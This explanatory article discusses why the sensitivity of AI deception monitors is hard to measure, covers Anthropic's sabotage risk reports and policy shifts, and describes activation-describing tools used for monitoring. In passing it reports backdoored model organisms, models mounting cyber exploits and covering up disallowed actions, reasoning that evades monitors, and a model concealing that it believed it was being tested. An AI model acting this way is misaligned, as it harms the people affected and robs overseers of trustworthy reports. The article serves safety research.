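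### Why sensitivity to deception is hard to measure

Developers can estimate specificity by reading the sessions that raised an alarm, but reading sessions without an alarm is a poor way to estimate sensitivity. If sabotage occurs in one session in 100,000 and the monitor misses 58% of cases, someone who reads 10,000 sessions without an alarm has only about a 6% chance of finding a miss.

The alternative is to test the monitor on known cases. By the rule of three, about 300 independent cases with no misses would be enough to show a miss rate below roughly 1%. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) write in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such cases don't yet exist for the kind of deception that worries safety researchers most. They consider this lack of cases the main bottleneck in research on AI deception.

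Smith and colleagues study strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. To label an example, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do. Smith and colleagues identify three ways the label can be wrong.

A misleading act may not be strategic. A scale from research on animals shows the difference. A stick insect deceives predators just by its shape. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet and then play in the garden, because it has learned that whining gets it outside. A poker player's bluff is the only clearly strategic act of the three, because the player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes.

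To find out whether the dog is more like the stick insect or the poker player, one could see what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably just learned a habit. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model by changing the prompt so that the target of the deception would believe something different, then checking whether the model changes its behaviour to match.

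Many model organisms may have learned to respond to a cue without trying to make anyone believe anything. One experiment trained a model to give wrong answers to any user called Alice, and another trained models to misbehave when a particular phrase appeared. Whether a latent detects such cases might not predict whether it detects strategic deception.

Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model intends to deceive. Chat models are usually honest by default, so researchers often place them in fictional scenarios that encourage deception. The model may treat the scenario as an instruction to play a deceptive character, without intending to mislead anyone. The party-game lies that the deception latents missed are similarly ambiguous because the prompt told the model to play ruthlessly. The latents failed to fire on false statements, but we can't say whether they would fail on strategic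 deception.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. Suppose a model gives one answer in one context and contradicts it in another. A researcher might label the second answer a lie, but the model may have accepted something in the second prompt and answered honestly. In that case the latent should not fire, but the researcher would count its inactivity as a miss.

Wrong labels can make a monitor look much better than it is. In a test set of 100 examples labelled deceptive, 60 might really be role-play and 40 strategic deception. If a latent fires on all 60 role-play examples and ten of the strategic ones, its measured sensitivity is 70%, but its sensitivity to strategic deception is 25%. In the earlier calculation, with the same 60% chance that a latent exists, a sensitivity of 25% gives a detection rate of 15%, so silence would lower the probability of sabotage only from 10% to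 8.6%.

Smith and colleagues examine five ways round these problems and conclude that each may help but that they seem insufficient alone:

- **Detect falsehood instead of intent.** Researchers would look for statements that the model itself believes to be false, but would still have to establish what it believes.
- **Take labels from the model's written reasoning.** This is sound for the models of 2025, but it may not remain so.
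- **Train model organisms.** Their beliefs and motives are about as hard to establish as those of ordinary models.
- **Collect deception in the wild.** Real cases avoid some of the artificiality of constructed tests, but have drawbacks of their own.
- **Train on simple cases and hope that the detector generalises.** This has often worked in machine learning, but researchers would still need realistic cases to check that it had worked.

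Later developments have affected two of these. Written reasoning has become a less reliable source of labels. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Real cases of misbehaviour, however, have become easier to find. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic's interpretability team has been investigating such incidents, which often involves working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The attempted cover-ups could be better test cases than party games, although researchers would still have to show that each one was strategic. A few incidents would also fall far short of the roughly 300 cases needed to support 99% detection.

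### The role of interpretability in published safety arguments

Anthropic published a practice version of a safety argument about misalignment in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) focused on Claude Opus 4 and concluded that the risk of the model's own misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible. They called the document a risk report because it describes the level of risk and does not argue that the risk met a fixed standard.

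They based the conclusion on the model's capabilities, its behavioural traits and the safeguards around it. They were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals, and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They did not consider these general points sufficient, so they also analysed the main routes to harm one by one. Their published summary does not mention interpretability.

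METR, an independent evaluator, and an internal team at Anthropic reviewed the report with access to additional evidence. Both endorsed its risk estimate but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence.

*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people. The resulting 60-page report covers nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. The traditional plan for such an argument has three pillars: capability, alignment and control. Bowman found this plan inadequate for current models, which can already "do a lot of quite scary things" when nobody monitors them. Evidence from latents would mainly belong to the alignment pillar, alongside behavioural tests, so even under the traditional plan the case would not have to depend on latents alone.

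Anthropic's policy has also moved away from the framework that Grosse's sketch used. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic now asks for analysis and arguments that make a strong case for safety, instead of tying requirements to AI Safety Levels. Its stated reason is that nobody can yet specify in detail which evaluations and safeguards future models will need. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, lists what the company commits to regardless of what its competitors do. Those commitments include describing a model's capabilities and Anthropic's own monitoring practices if the model reaches the threshold for high-stakes sabotage. Anthropic could list a latent-based monitor among those practices without having to show that the monitor catches every sabotage attempt.

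Anthropic's interpretability researchers are now putting more effort into monitoring. In a December 2026 statement, Lindsey explained that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain, while monitoring has become more urgent. If models do more of their thinking without writing it down, people who read only the outputs and written reasoning may miss more problems. Monitoring activations could catch some of them.

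Some newer tools do not use a fixed dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings by independent methods.

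Tools that translate activations into text have no fixed list of latents from which a concept could be missing. But their training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so a description may omit something that matters to an auditor but contributes little to the activation. A description that doesn't mention deception is evidence of honesty only to the extent that descriptions usually mention deception when it is present. Measuring this would require the same labelled cases that Smith and colleagues found lacking. Lindsey reports that these tools now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that the monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
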